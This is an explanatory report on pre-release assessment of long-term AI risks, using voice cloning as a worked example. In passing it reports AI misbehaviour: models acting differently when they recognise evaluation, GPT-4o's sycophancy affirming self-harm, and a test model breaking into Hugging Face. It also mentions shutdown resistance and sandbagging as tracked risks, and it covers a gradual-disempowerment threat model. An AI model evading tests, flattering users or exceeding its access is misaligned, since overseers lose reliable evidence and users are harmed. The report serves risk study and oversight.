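# Assessing the long-term risks of new AI capabilities before release

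## Why assess a new AI capability before release, and why it is hard

Long-term risk assessment of a new AI capability means estimating, before release, how several years of wide use would affect people, firms and institutions. It draws on the safety analysis of aircraft and nuclear plants, the staged testing of new drugs, and technology assessment, the practice of advising legislatures on the likely effects of new technology. AI companies already test their models before release and base release decisions partly on the results. Those tests mostly concern what a model can do and whether it misbehaves. Effects that build up slowly, as people come to rely on a system or change their habits because of it, get much less attention.

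A good running example is voice cloning software, which takes a short recording of somebody and then speaks any text in that person's voice, well enough to fool a relative. A *capability* is something an AI system can do, whether or not anyone may use it yet, so voice cloning is a capability from the day the software works, even if it runs only on one laboratory machine. *Deployment* means making the capability available to users, and it comes in degrees. The developer (the company or group that builds the system) might offer cloning to a few clinics whose patients are about to lose their speech, or to anyone with a phone. An *externality* is a harm or benefit to people who neither use nor sell the system, such as a pensioner who wires money to a stranger speaking in her grandson's voice.

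*Reversibility* is how far anyone can undo a release, and its effects, once harm comes to light. A developer that runs voice cloning on its own servers can switch it off in an afternoon, but it can't do this for copies of the model that others run after it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can recall open weights, and that users can remove the safeguards from them more easily. Even when a developer can shut the model down, many of the effects remain. For example, a bank that has stopped accepting voices as proof of identity will not start again just because one company left the market.

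### Three dates

Arguments about when a technology "arrives" often run together three different dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, separate them:

- the date when a system with the capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it;
- the date when widely used products or workflows include it;
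- the date when it begins to have measurable effects at scale, on productivity, jobs or national security for instance.

The distinction concerns AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level, but it applies equally well to narrower capabilities. For voice cloning, the dates would be the first working demonstration, the year the feature appears in ordinary apps, and the year fraud statistics change noticeably. People who disagree about timing may have different dates in mind. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

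A technology's effects can come long after its first adoption. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. But they warn against expecting the same delay with AI, because companies can distribute software almost instantly through the cloud; ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

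An assessment before release has to take place while the developer can still withhold the capability from everyone. Software has drastically shortened that period, but it has done less to speed up how banks, courts and schools change their rules. As a result, a great many people will probably use a new capability for years before anyone can measure its effects.

Some harms can occur before a capability is in mass use. A few fraudsters with early access to voice cloning could do damage in the first week, whereas a general loss of trust in telephone calls would require millions of users. Sarma and colleagues conclude that safety and security measures should be timed to the first date, while labour and education policy can be timed to the third, which leaves more time to observe and adjust.

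### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying dilemma in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the arguments around it.

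Those arguments are mostly about what makes a mistake expensive. Collingridge used *control cost* for the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out wrong. Where nobody knows that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, so that an error wastes less money. He also asked how long people would need to discover and correct a mistake, and how much worse off it would leave them than the right choice. In his account, technologies that do badly on these counts tend to have long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the space shuttle. Competition makes mistakes even harder to correct once every rival is perfecting the same design, as do experts committed to that design.

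Voice cloning can become hard to withdraw, even though it looks like an easy case by that list. An app is small and cheap, unlike the data centres behind large AI models, and it runs on phones people already own. But call centres may reorganise their staffing around synthetic speech, film studios may write it into contracts, and banks may replace their identity checks. Withdrawing the app would then mean undoing arrangements that its developer never made and may not know about.

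Collingridge did not take the dilemma so literally that assessment before release would be pointless. As Genus and Stirling explain, knowledge about similar decisions can help to avoid big mistakes even without operational knowledge of the new technology. For example, we can predict before any deployment data exists that impostors will want voice cloning. It is harder to tell from early evidence how many will use it, how often they'll succeed, and how banks and families will respond.

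Collingridge's own remedy was to move in small steps, keep several technical options open, monitor decisions long after making them, and be ready to reverse even deep commitments. In Genus and Stirling's reading, the weak point is that he never explained how to determine in advance who counts as affected, or how those people would gain any influence over the decision. This gap is serious for externalities, because even a developer that knows its customers has no list of the people those customers will phone.

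### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe a related problem for policymakers, the "evidence dilemma", in a report that drew on more than 100 experts and on nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. Waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed in the meantime. However, a government that acts early may entrench a measure that doesn't work or does harm, so rules can become hard to change as well as the technologies that mainly worried Collingridge.

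Several developers faced a version of this dilemma in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards. If no attack follows, that won't show whether the safeguards prevented one or were unnecessary, which is why experience alone resolves the dilemma so slowly.

Waiting for clear evidence can also lead to the systematic neglect of certain risks, as Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) observe in the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Slow and diffuse risks seem the most likely to be neglected, because a gradual decline in trust, unlike a fraud, has no identifiable victim or sum of money lost. Bengio and colleagues propose transparency and early risk assessment to gather evidence before committing to a release.

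Reversibility is a reason to favor delay, but it doesn't settle the decision. A developer that has held back a voice-cloning model for too long can still release it, but it can't take back the weights once it has published them. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, because a patient who loses her speech this winter, before anyone has recorded her voice, gains little from a release next winter.

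### The Office of Technology Assessment

Eight years before Collingridge's book, the US Congress created an agency to supply early evidence of this kind. Technology assessment developed in the United States in the 1960s, when members of Congress felt at a disadvantage to the executive branch's experts. According to *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Congressional Research Service, 2020), Senator Edward Bartlett objected in 1963 that committees relied on testimony from the same scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned".

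The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 created the Office of Technology Assessment to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Its governing board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and most requests for studies had to come from committee chairs or the board. The law barred the office from running laboratories or test facilities, so it relied on analysis, expert panels and outside contractors. It set out options and left the choice to Congress. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, on a budget that peaked at $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995. *The OTA Legacy*, which the office published, gives its closing date as September 29, 1995.

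Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment for both financial and political reasons. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written while closure was still a proposal, links the plan to the Contract With America, the Republican leadership's programme, and to the wish to cut spending. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the budget, argued that other congressional agencies did much the same work. Older complaints also contributed. Critics had accused the office of liberal bias, especially in its study of President Reagan's missile defence plan, and had said for years that its reports arrived after the votes. Senator Daniel Inouye rejected the claim of duplication, replying that the General Accounting Office, one of the agencies proposed to take over the work, employed auditors and accountants rather than scientists.

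The duplication argument now looks weak. That same agency, now the Government Accountability Office, produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. The comparison is rough because the old office's 750 documents include many short papers, but its successors plainly did not take on all of its work. The complaint about speed has held up better. Participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University recalled that reports could take 18 months or more. At the end of 2025, by Sarma and colleagues' count, four AI laboratories released major new models within 25 days. At the old office's pace, an assessment of a single model would come out long after its developer had replaced it. This is a reason to assess capabilities instead, since they persist from one model to the next.

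Congress never repealed the 1972 law. The House voted $6 million to revive the office in 2019, but the final budget left the money out.

### What a test of the model leaves out

Critics writing for the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute in Washington, also faulted the office for failing to trace the social effects that arise when seemingly unrelated technologies interact, according to the Congressional Research Service. They said, too, that it had not made clear when one technology can set off a cascade of further changes. These criticisms apply more strongly to the ordinary testing of AI models.

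That testing has two main forms. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with scores, and red-teaming is a search by people or programs for ways to make the system misbehave. Both have trouble even with what they are designed to measure. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues stress that the worst behaviour testers find sets only a lower limit on the worst the system could do. In April 2025 OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how sycophantic its model GPT-4o had become, and the model then affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Some models also recognise tests and behave differently in them. When the safety organisation Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment (roughly, whether its behaviour matches what its makers intend).

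Even if testers solved all of those problems, testing a model could not reveal how people will respond to it, because their responses are not properties of the model. A perfect test of a voice-cloning system would measure how often listeners mistake the copy for the original, and how often the system refuses to imitate someone who has not consented. It would not show whether banks will drop voice checks before or after the first wave of fraud, whether families will agree on passwords, or whether guilty people will start dismissing genuine recordings as fakes. Some of these responses would reduce the harm, but others, such as dismissing genuine recordings, would be harmful themselves.

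Persuasion research illustrates the gap between an AI system's performance in tests and its effects in the real world. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report an experiment in which people shifted their beliefs about trivia answers by 17 percentage points after talking with an AI system, compared with 9 points after talking with other people. Yet by early 2026 they had found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread outside the laboratory. They suggest this is because distributing a message often costs more than writing it, and because people have more to lose from being wrong in real life. These conditions depend on audiences and media, so they can change even if the model does not.

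Laboratory tests can also miss an effect entirely. Dai and colleagues, cited by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, analysed posts on a ChatGPT discussion forum and found sharp increases in talk of attachment and emotional dependence nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on the subject. Dependence develops over many conversations, so a test built from single exchanges is unlikely to catch it. Because laboratory results can overstate one effect and miss another, a developer can't correct them with a simple margin of safety.

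Research on these wider effects is thin. The Singapore Consensus, to which more than 100 participants from 13 countries contributed after a meeting in May 2026, describes the science of evaluating AI's impacts on society as "emerging" and the assessment of those impacts as "greatly under-emphasized in current research". It attributes this to the subject itself, because the consequences are diffuse and systemic, and many lie in the future, so high confidence is hard to reach. The science draws on academic studies, companies' reports about usage, and the analysis of incidents. The Consensus adds that structured methods for analysing risks before they occur, long familiar in nuclear safety and flight control, are not yet common in AI. It also asks researchers to consider the estimated 6.8 billion people who do not use generative AI. Any effect on those people is an externality that usage data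 will not show.

An assessment of long-term risk could begin with the assessors choosing a capability and tracing its risk pathways, the chains of steps by which it could lead to harm. They then test the system, run trials with people, and use the results to estimate what years of wide use would do across the economy. If the findings allow it, the developer makes a limited release and monitors the effects. Whoever has the authority then decides, subject to any legal duties, whether to release the capability, test it further or withhold it. After any release, the assessors keep comparing their predictions with events.

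## Choosing what to assess and tracing how harm could develop

Nobody could study the long-term effects of every new capability. Assessors therefore need a trigger, a rule for when a capability is new enough, or dangerous enough, to justify the work. There are four plausible tests:

- the capability crosses a threshold that its developer set in advance;
- it lets people do far more than existing tools do;
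- it reaches a new kind of user or setting;
- its effects would be hard to undo.

### When to start an assessment

The large AI companies rely mostly on thresholds. Google, for instance, identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum capabilities a model would need for each. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls these minimums "Critical Capability Levels", and the company's staff test new models to see how close they are to reaching them. The main advantage of a threshold is that the company commits itself before it has a finished product to sell. But a company cannot set a threshold for a harm nobody has imagined, so thresholds work worst for capabilities unlike any that came before.

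Companies are also finding it harder to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In a February note on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

OpenAI met the same difficulty six months later with its Astra model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "Critical" capability as one that creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and it requires safeguards for such a capability even during development. On 7 August, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded that it could not rule out such a capability in Astra and immediately tightened its controls. By 1 September it had more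 evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model met the threshold because, with the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Acting whenever a capability cannot be ruled out will lead to some unnecessary assessments, but in this case it let OpenAI tighten its controls more than three weeks earlier than if it had waited for proof.

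Even that version of the trigger works only if somebody suspects the capability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, so it was not running its new monitoring on that model.

Whether a new capability counts as a marked jump over existing tools depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice weapon-maker with the help available from 2021 tools. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed dates like these let assessors see how small gains add up. If they compared each release only with the one before, ten releases that each sped up a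 task by 25% could all pass as minor, although together they would make the task about nine times as fast. Google compares a new version with the last one it fully assessed, so small gains accumulate until they prompt a new review, but the gain must also be large enough to undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

Some jumps in capability are large enough to detect without precise measurement. Bengio and colleagues report that new models abruptly increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

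A new kind of user or setting can justify an assessment even when the model has not changed. OpenAI's examples are publishing a model's weights, adding significant new features, and letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). An assessment of voice cloning in a few speech clinics, where staff know every patient, is of little use once the same software is available to anyone with a phone. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, recommend asking early whether a planned setting is high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure, the military or AI research itself. A developer can identify the setting from its release plan. Stix and colleagues focus on settings, permissions and access because researchers still understand too little about how a model's own capabilities and tendencies lead to a loss of control.

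Reversibility needs its own test because it is easy to confuse with severity. Stix and colleagues grade loss-of-control scenarios separately on severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and on how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. A wave of fraud might be severe but brief, while a habit of distrusting every phone call might be mild at any given moment but last for decades. Developers can also overestimate how reversible their own releases are. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to twelve months, so a company that can switch off its own service may have less than a year before others release the same capability as open weights, which nobody can withdraw.

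Voice cloning crosses none of the thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI have set. It would still qualify for assessment under the setting test if the developer opened it to everyone, and under the reversibility test if the developer published the weights. Both tests take almost no effort to apply, so it makes sense to apply them to every release and to do at least a short assessment whenever a release meets any one of the four tests.

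### What the developers' frameworks cover

The three companies' thresholds overlap a good deal.

| Framework | Areas with thresholds | Harm that counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves AI | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Existential threats, or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" |
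| Google, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Severe harm, reached by foreseeable paths |

None of the three companies sets a threshold for gradual losses of work, skills, trust or human companionship. Some of their categories do involve effects on society as a whole. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers progress fast enough to upset the global balance of power, and Google worries that automated AI research could reduce society's ability to manage the risks. But both concerns are about change that comes too fast, and most of the effects this kind of assessment is meant to catch come slowly.

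OpenAI is the most explicit about why. It tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- somebody can identify a causal pathway to severe harm;
- tests of the model can closely track the potential for that harm;
- the harm would be severe;
- it is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about, at that scale or cost, with earlier tools;
- it is "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or that no feasible remedy exists.

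A slow decline of trust in telephone calls would fail the second criterion, because no test of a voice-cloning model can track it closely. It would probably fail the last one too, because nobody notices the decline on any particular day, and at every stage somebody can point to an untried remedy.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, arguing that many of its problems need society-wide solutions. Google has thresholds for harmful manipulation, so the same persuasive model could trigger a special assessment at Google but not at OpenAI. OpenAI also keeps a second list of capabilities to research before it tracks them, but the five entries, which include resisting shutdown and deliberately underperforming in safety tests, are also about weapons and control.

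There is a fair case for keeping the thresholds in these frameworks narrow. A threshold is only useful if somebody can test for it, and a company that tried to track every social effect might lose sight of the worst ones. All three companies also deal with other harms elsewhere. Anthropic refers to its usage rules and its research on societal impacts, for example, and OpenAI studies its models' effects on emotional well-being. However, OpenAI's and Google's frameworks make release depend on adequate safeguards, and no finding about emotional dependence would trigger that requirement. Anthropic's policy binds the company less tightly. Since February 2026 it has separated the company's own plans from the safeguards it recommends to the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

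The same gap may also appear in laws, since legislators have borrowed from these documents. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the laws that built on such frameworks.

The companies revise their frameworks often, so the gap could close. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had amended it four times by July. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation in a May 2026 document on legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced changes to the framework, but the planned changes concern monitoring, alignment and security, not slow social effects.

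### From the setting to the risk pathway

Once something has triggered an assessment, the assessors have to work out how harm could occur. Engineers have a well-tried method for this called *probabilistic risk assessment*, which gained prominence during the Apollo space programme. For a nuclear plant, they list the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core, estimate how likely each one is, and add safety measures where the sequences are easiest to interrupt.

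*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method needs changes before it fits AI. A neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates, as a power grid divides into generators, transformers and breakers, and an AI system may fail in a way nobody anticipated. The paper therefore asks assessors to estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as a factor of ten, and to give the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. To avoid assessing only familiar dangers, assessors go systematically through what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of life it could affect.

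All of this requires a specific setting. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) uses the example of a publicly owned rail company with 1,000 employees. The company wants to use AI to rank applicants for the safety-critical job of rail operations controller. Recruiters can also question a chatbot about the candidates. The assessors read policies and organisation charts, which AI can help to summarise, but only interviews are likely to reveal informal shortcuts and time pressure. These matter because the ranking determines which applications recruiters see first, and a recruiter in a hurry may just take the top few. The AI would then have far more influence over hiring than anyone intended, and the model's accuracy score would not show this.

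Holmes and colleagues call such a description a "linking mechanism" because it connects what the system does to how people use it, and then to an outcome. They turn the worries of the people involved into things that can be observed, so the question of whether staff are losing critical skills becomes a measure of over-reliance. They also distinguish between what assessors can learn from the model's outputs and what they can learn only by watching people at work.

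The method suits an organisation deciding whether to adopt a tool. It is harder to use for a developer planning a general release, because there is no single workplace to visit. The developer can examine a few likely settings, but the people harmed most may be in one it did not pick.

### A worked example

Suppose that a developer plans to offer a voice-cloning app to everyone. (The example and all of its figures are invented.) The assessors begin with the people affected: users who have lost their speech, actors whose voices others might copy, banks, telephone companies, and anyone who answers a phone. On that last group they notice that hospitals ring patients about urgent test results. Working forward from the app and backward from a missed call, they draw this pathway:

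| Step | Chance per year | Assumption | Observation that would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals run a large campaign of calls in the cloned voices of hospital staff | 0.3 | Cloning is more profitable than hiring people to make the calls | Test callers with the app fool no more people per hour than callers without it |
| Given the campaign, hospitals and telephone companies fail to stop it | 0.2 | Hospitals have no quick way to prove who is calling | In a drill, hospitals set up a verified call-back line within weeks |
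| Given that failure, so many patients ignore genuine calls that urgent treatment comes late | 0.5 | Patients who distrust a call will not ring back to check | In a trial, patients who know about the fraud ring back and get their results |

The last column is probably the most useful, though it is easy to leave out. An assumption that no observation could refute is a guess that will stay in the assessment permanently. Here the assessors could check all three assumptions before release, at least roughly.

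The probability of the whole chain in one year is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%. We can multiply the figures because each later one is the probability of a step given that the previous step has happened. Over ten years, the chance that the whole chain happens at least once is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. This calculation treats the risk as the same every year and unaffected by earlier years, which can't be quite right because both hospitals and criminals would learn from a first campaign.

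Uncertainty in the figures is a bigger problem, because errors in the three estimates compound when they are multiplied. If each could be half or double the estimate, a modest error for this sort of judgement, the ten-year risk could be anywhere from about 4% to about 94%. The low end comes from a yearly risk of 0.15 × 0.1 × 0.25, or about 0.4%, and the high end from a yearly risk of 0.6 × 0.4 × 1.0, or 24%.

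The risk reaches either extreme only if all three errors are in the same direction. If each figure were equally likely to be half or double, independently of the others, the ten-year risk would be either 14% or 46% three times out of four. But the errors are often related. An assessor who underrates the ingenuity of criminals is likely to overrate the hospitals' defences as well.

An estimate this loose can't serve as a pass-or-fail test for release. Under a rule such as "release if the ten-year risk is under 20%", the developer could get whichever answer it liked by slightly adjusting one number. The estimate still has several uses.

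The yearly risk is the product of the values for each step, so a measure that halves any one of them halves the risk, whatever the true values are. The developer can therefore compare remedies by asking which step is cheapest to halve. A call-back line for hospitals may well cost less than stopping every criminal from getting the app.

The table also shows how much a given piece of research would narrow the estimate. If a trial confirmed the figure for the last step exactly, the ten-year range would shrink from 4–94% to about 7–72%. Confirming two steps would narrow it to 14–46%. Two experts who disagree about the total can use the table to find which step they disagree about, then look for evidence on that step.

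Sometimes the width of the range doesn't matter. If the harm were grave and permanent, a 4% chance might be reason enough to hold the app back without a more precise estimate. Any such total also covers only one pathway. Other pathways add to the risk, including some that nobody has thought of, and Wisakanto and colleagues advise leaving a generous margin for these.

### Evidence at three levels, and the safety case

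The three steps in the example need different kinds of evidence. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) divides evaluation into three levels: what the system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society once many people use it. For voice cloning, a test of the system measures how closely a copy matches the original voice. A study of users measures how often listeners mistake the copy for the real voice, or how often a caller gives up when the app refuses. A study of society examines whether hospitals change their procedures and whether patients keep answering the phone.

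Each level depends on the one before, but results at one level don't determine results at the next. An acoustically perfect copy of a voice may fool few people if hospital calls follow a script that outsiders don't know, and a poor copy may do great damage because frightened people don't listen closely. System tests are the cheapest and by far the most common. Evidence about society is the scarcest before release, so assessors usually have to judge the last step in a pathway from drills, surveys, and comparisons with older technologies.

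Assessors can bring the evidence together in a *safety case*, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, with its assumptions stated. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long required safety cases. Assessors start with one overall claim, such as "offering this app to the public will not make hospital calls unreliable", and break it into smaller claims until they have evidence for each. A risk pathway helps because if they can show that any one of its steps is very unlikely, they have shown that the whole pathway is very unlikely.

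OpenAI lists three claims that a developer might make about malicious users: they can't get the model to help, monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable harm, or only trustworthy people have access. If only a few clinics could use a voice-cloning model, the claim about access would be strong. After a public release, the developer could no longer make that claim and would have to rely on refusals and monitoring. A safety case therefore has to specify the use it covers.

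Google requires a safety case for models that reach its critical levels. Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" for safety at each of its thresholds. It stopped structuring these recommendations around fixed safety levels because it can't yet specify which tests or protections will be sufficient. For sabotage by AI, it expects early arguments to be simple and based on what the model cannot do. As models improve, developers will have to add evidence about monitoring and about whether the model tends to deceive. Anthropic concedes that this flexibility has a drawback, since companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

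The main attraction of a safety case is that it shifts the burden of proof to those who want to release. But the developer usually writes it and wants a particular answer, and any harm missing from the list of claims will be missing from the argument. Claims about long-term effects also depend on people the developer doesn't control. If the argument relies on hospitals keeping a call-back line, it stops being valid if they close the line to save money. The developer therefore has to keep checking such assumptions for as long as the app is available.

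### Gradual disempowerment

Drawing pathways works best for harms that are distinct events, but some long-term harms might never involve one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose most of their influence over society without any AI system rebelling or any sudden leap in capability.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve human interests at all. One reason is that people vote, buy things and make demands. Another is that firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so neither can neglect people for long. If AI does this work more cheaply, that need disappears. Competition pushes each firm and government to switch, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. The losses then reinforce one another. People who earn less have less political influence, and a government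 that raises its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil money, whose rulers depend little on their citizens.

There are several good objections. People could keep owning the companies and the machines, since property rights don't depend on having a job. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they are a powerful group in most democracies. If AI systems do what their users want, millions of people will also have constantly available advisers to warn them that they are losing influence and help them organise. Farmers' descendants kept the vote after mechanisation replaced most farm labour.

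The historical objection is the weakest, because those descendants found other work that employers needed. The others are stronger, but they depend on conditions that may not last. Most people own little capital, and legislatures can rewrite property law. Pensioners have working children and a long record of contributions. Advisers can help people organise only if those people still have some way to apply pressure. No one can settle from first principles how these considerations balance.

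 No society has yet let AI do most of its work, so direct evidence is lacking on both sides.

The argument is hard for assessors to apply because it gives them no specific event whose probability they could estimate, and no single release causes the outcome. If forty releases from various companies each moved 2% of the decisions still in human hands over to AI systems, every assessor would report a small effect, but people would end up with about 45% of the decisions they started with. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study of loss of control because it is so uncertain. That is reasonable for a classification built from concrete scenarios, but if every assessor does the same, nobody will examine the possibility.

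A better approach is to track the trend across all releases and say in advance what would count against the theory. Assessors could follow the share of national income that goes to wages, the share of government revenue that comes from taxing wages, and the share of official decisions that a person still reviews. If AI took over a growing part of the work for years while ordinary people's incomes and political influence held steady, the theory would look much weaker. Economic forecasts can supply some of the expected values for these measures. For a single release, assessors can ask whether it speeds up any of these trends, and whether the organisations adopting it could go back to relying on people.

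### A society's readiness

The same capability can do different amounts of harm in different places. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* accounts for this by adapting methods from the study of resilience. It uses indicators to measure a society's vulnerability to AI-related risks, its "resilience capital" and its "transformation potential". For voice cloning, vulnerability might include the number of patients hospitals can reach only by telephone. Resilience capital would be whatever helps a country absorb the shock and recover, such as a fraud office with enough staff. Transformation potential would be the ability to change how hospitals communicate with patients, perhaps by sending test results through a secure app.

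The worked example can account for readiness in its second step, the probability that hospitals and telephone companies fail to stop the fraud, which was originally set at 0.2. For the same model, this probability might be 0.05 in a country where hospitals already have call-back lines, and the ten-year risk would fall from 26% to about 7%. In a country with overstretched hospitals and no fraud office, it might be 0.6, and the risk would rise to about 61%.

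This lets developers and governments prepare society for a model, as well as change or withhold it. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a fourth main area of safety research, alongside risk assessment, safer development and control, because growing numbers of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough. Developers could also use the framework's indicators to help set thresholds, accepting a more capable model where defences are strong and requiring more safeguards where they are weak.

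Indicators are difficult to convert into probabilities. A count of fraud investigators doesn't measure how quickly they would act, and a country may score well for having a plan that its hospitals ignore. Drills are a useful check because they measure the response itself. Developers may also use a high score as an excuse to pass the costs of their product on to hospitals and banks that never agreed to bear them.

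Knowing how countries differ in readiness is most useful when a developer can act on it. A company that runs voice cloning on its own servers can open the service in one country at a time, as hospitals there become ready. Published weights are available everywhere on the same day, so assessors of an open release need figures for the least prepared countries as well as the developer's own.

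## Trials with people before release

Many of the assumptions in a risk pathway concern what people will do, so assessors have to check them by watching people. For instance, they could recruit 200 callers, give the voice-cloning app to half of them, and compare how many people each group fools per hour. An experiment like this, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system, is called an *uplift study*. Other trials measure whether using a system for weeks makes its users lonelier or changes their opinions.

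The most informative of these experiments are randomised, so chance decides who gets the capability. If callers could choose, the most talented impostors might all pick the app, and researchers couldn't tell how much of their success came from the app and how much from talent. With enough people, random assignment spreads talent and every other trait roughly evenly across the groups, including traits nobody thought to measure.

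### How to build a trial

The researchers have to choose a comparison condition, which is what the other group gets instead, and this choice can reverse the result. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews research on chatbots built for emotional relationships. In one experiment, such a chatbot eased loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal did, and about as much as talking with a human stranger. In another, texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. A developer that wants to know what a release would change needs the comparison closest to what its users would otherwise do, which for many people today is using an older chatbot.

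Trials also need to last long enough for first impressions to wear off. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk with a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Some versions behaved like a friend and others were distant. After the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, so a one-day test would have overstated the friendly versions' lasting advantage nearly threefold.

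The researchers should publish their main outcome and how they will analyse it before they see any data. If they test twenty unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect even if the capability affects none of them. Publishing the plan first, known as preregistration, lets readers check that nobody picked the outcome afterwards.

A stopping rule sets out in advance what would end the trial early. Checking the data repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. With five evenly spaced checks, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. Drug trials usually deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at the early checks and having an independent committee do the checking. For AI trials, it makes sense to stop more readily for harm than for success, since a needless stop delays release by some months,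 while a missed harm may reach millions of people. Some events, such as a suicide attempt after a conversation with the chatbot, should pause a trial regardless of the statistics.

Kirk and colleagues gave every participant a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. They also sent out educational material each week, and at the end they explained the study and offered resources on relationships with AI. It is harder to decide whether to admit people in poor mental health. Excluding them protects them during the trial, but the developer will then release the product to them without knowing how they react. A reasonable compromise is to admit them in a later round, with a clinician in regular contact, once other volunteers have come through without serious harm. (People who answer the phone in a voice-cloning trial may not have volunteered for anything, a problem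 that grows with limited release.)

### An uplift trial in a laboratory

AI models can outperform experts on written tests of biology, which has raised fears that they could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much the models help beginners with hands-on laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Together, the tasks imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The participants received no training in the tasks.

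The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. So when the researchers decided, after the laboratory work had ended, to lower the standard for success in the virus task, they could not have known which group the change would favour.

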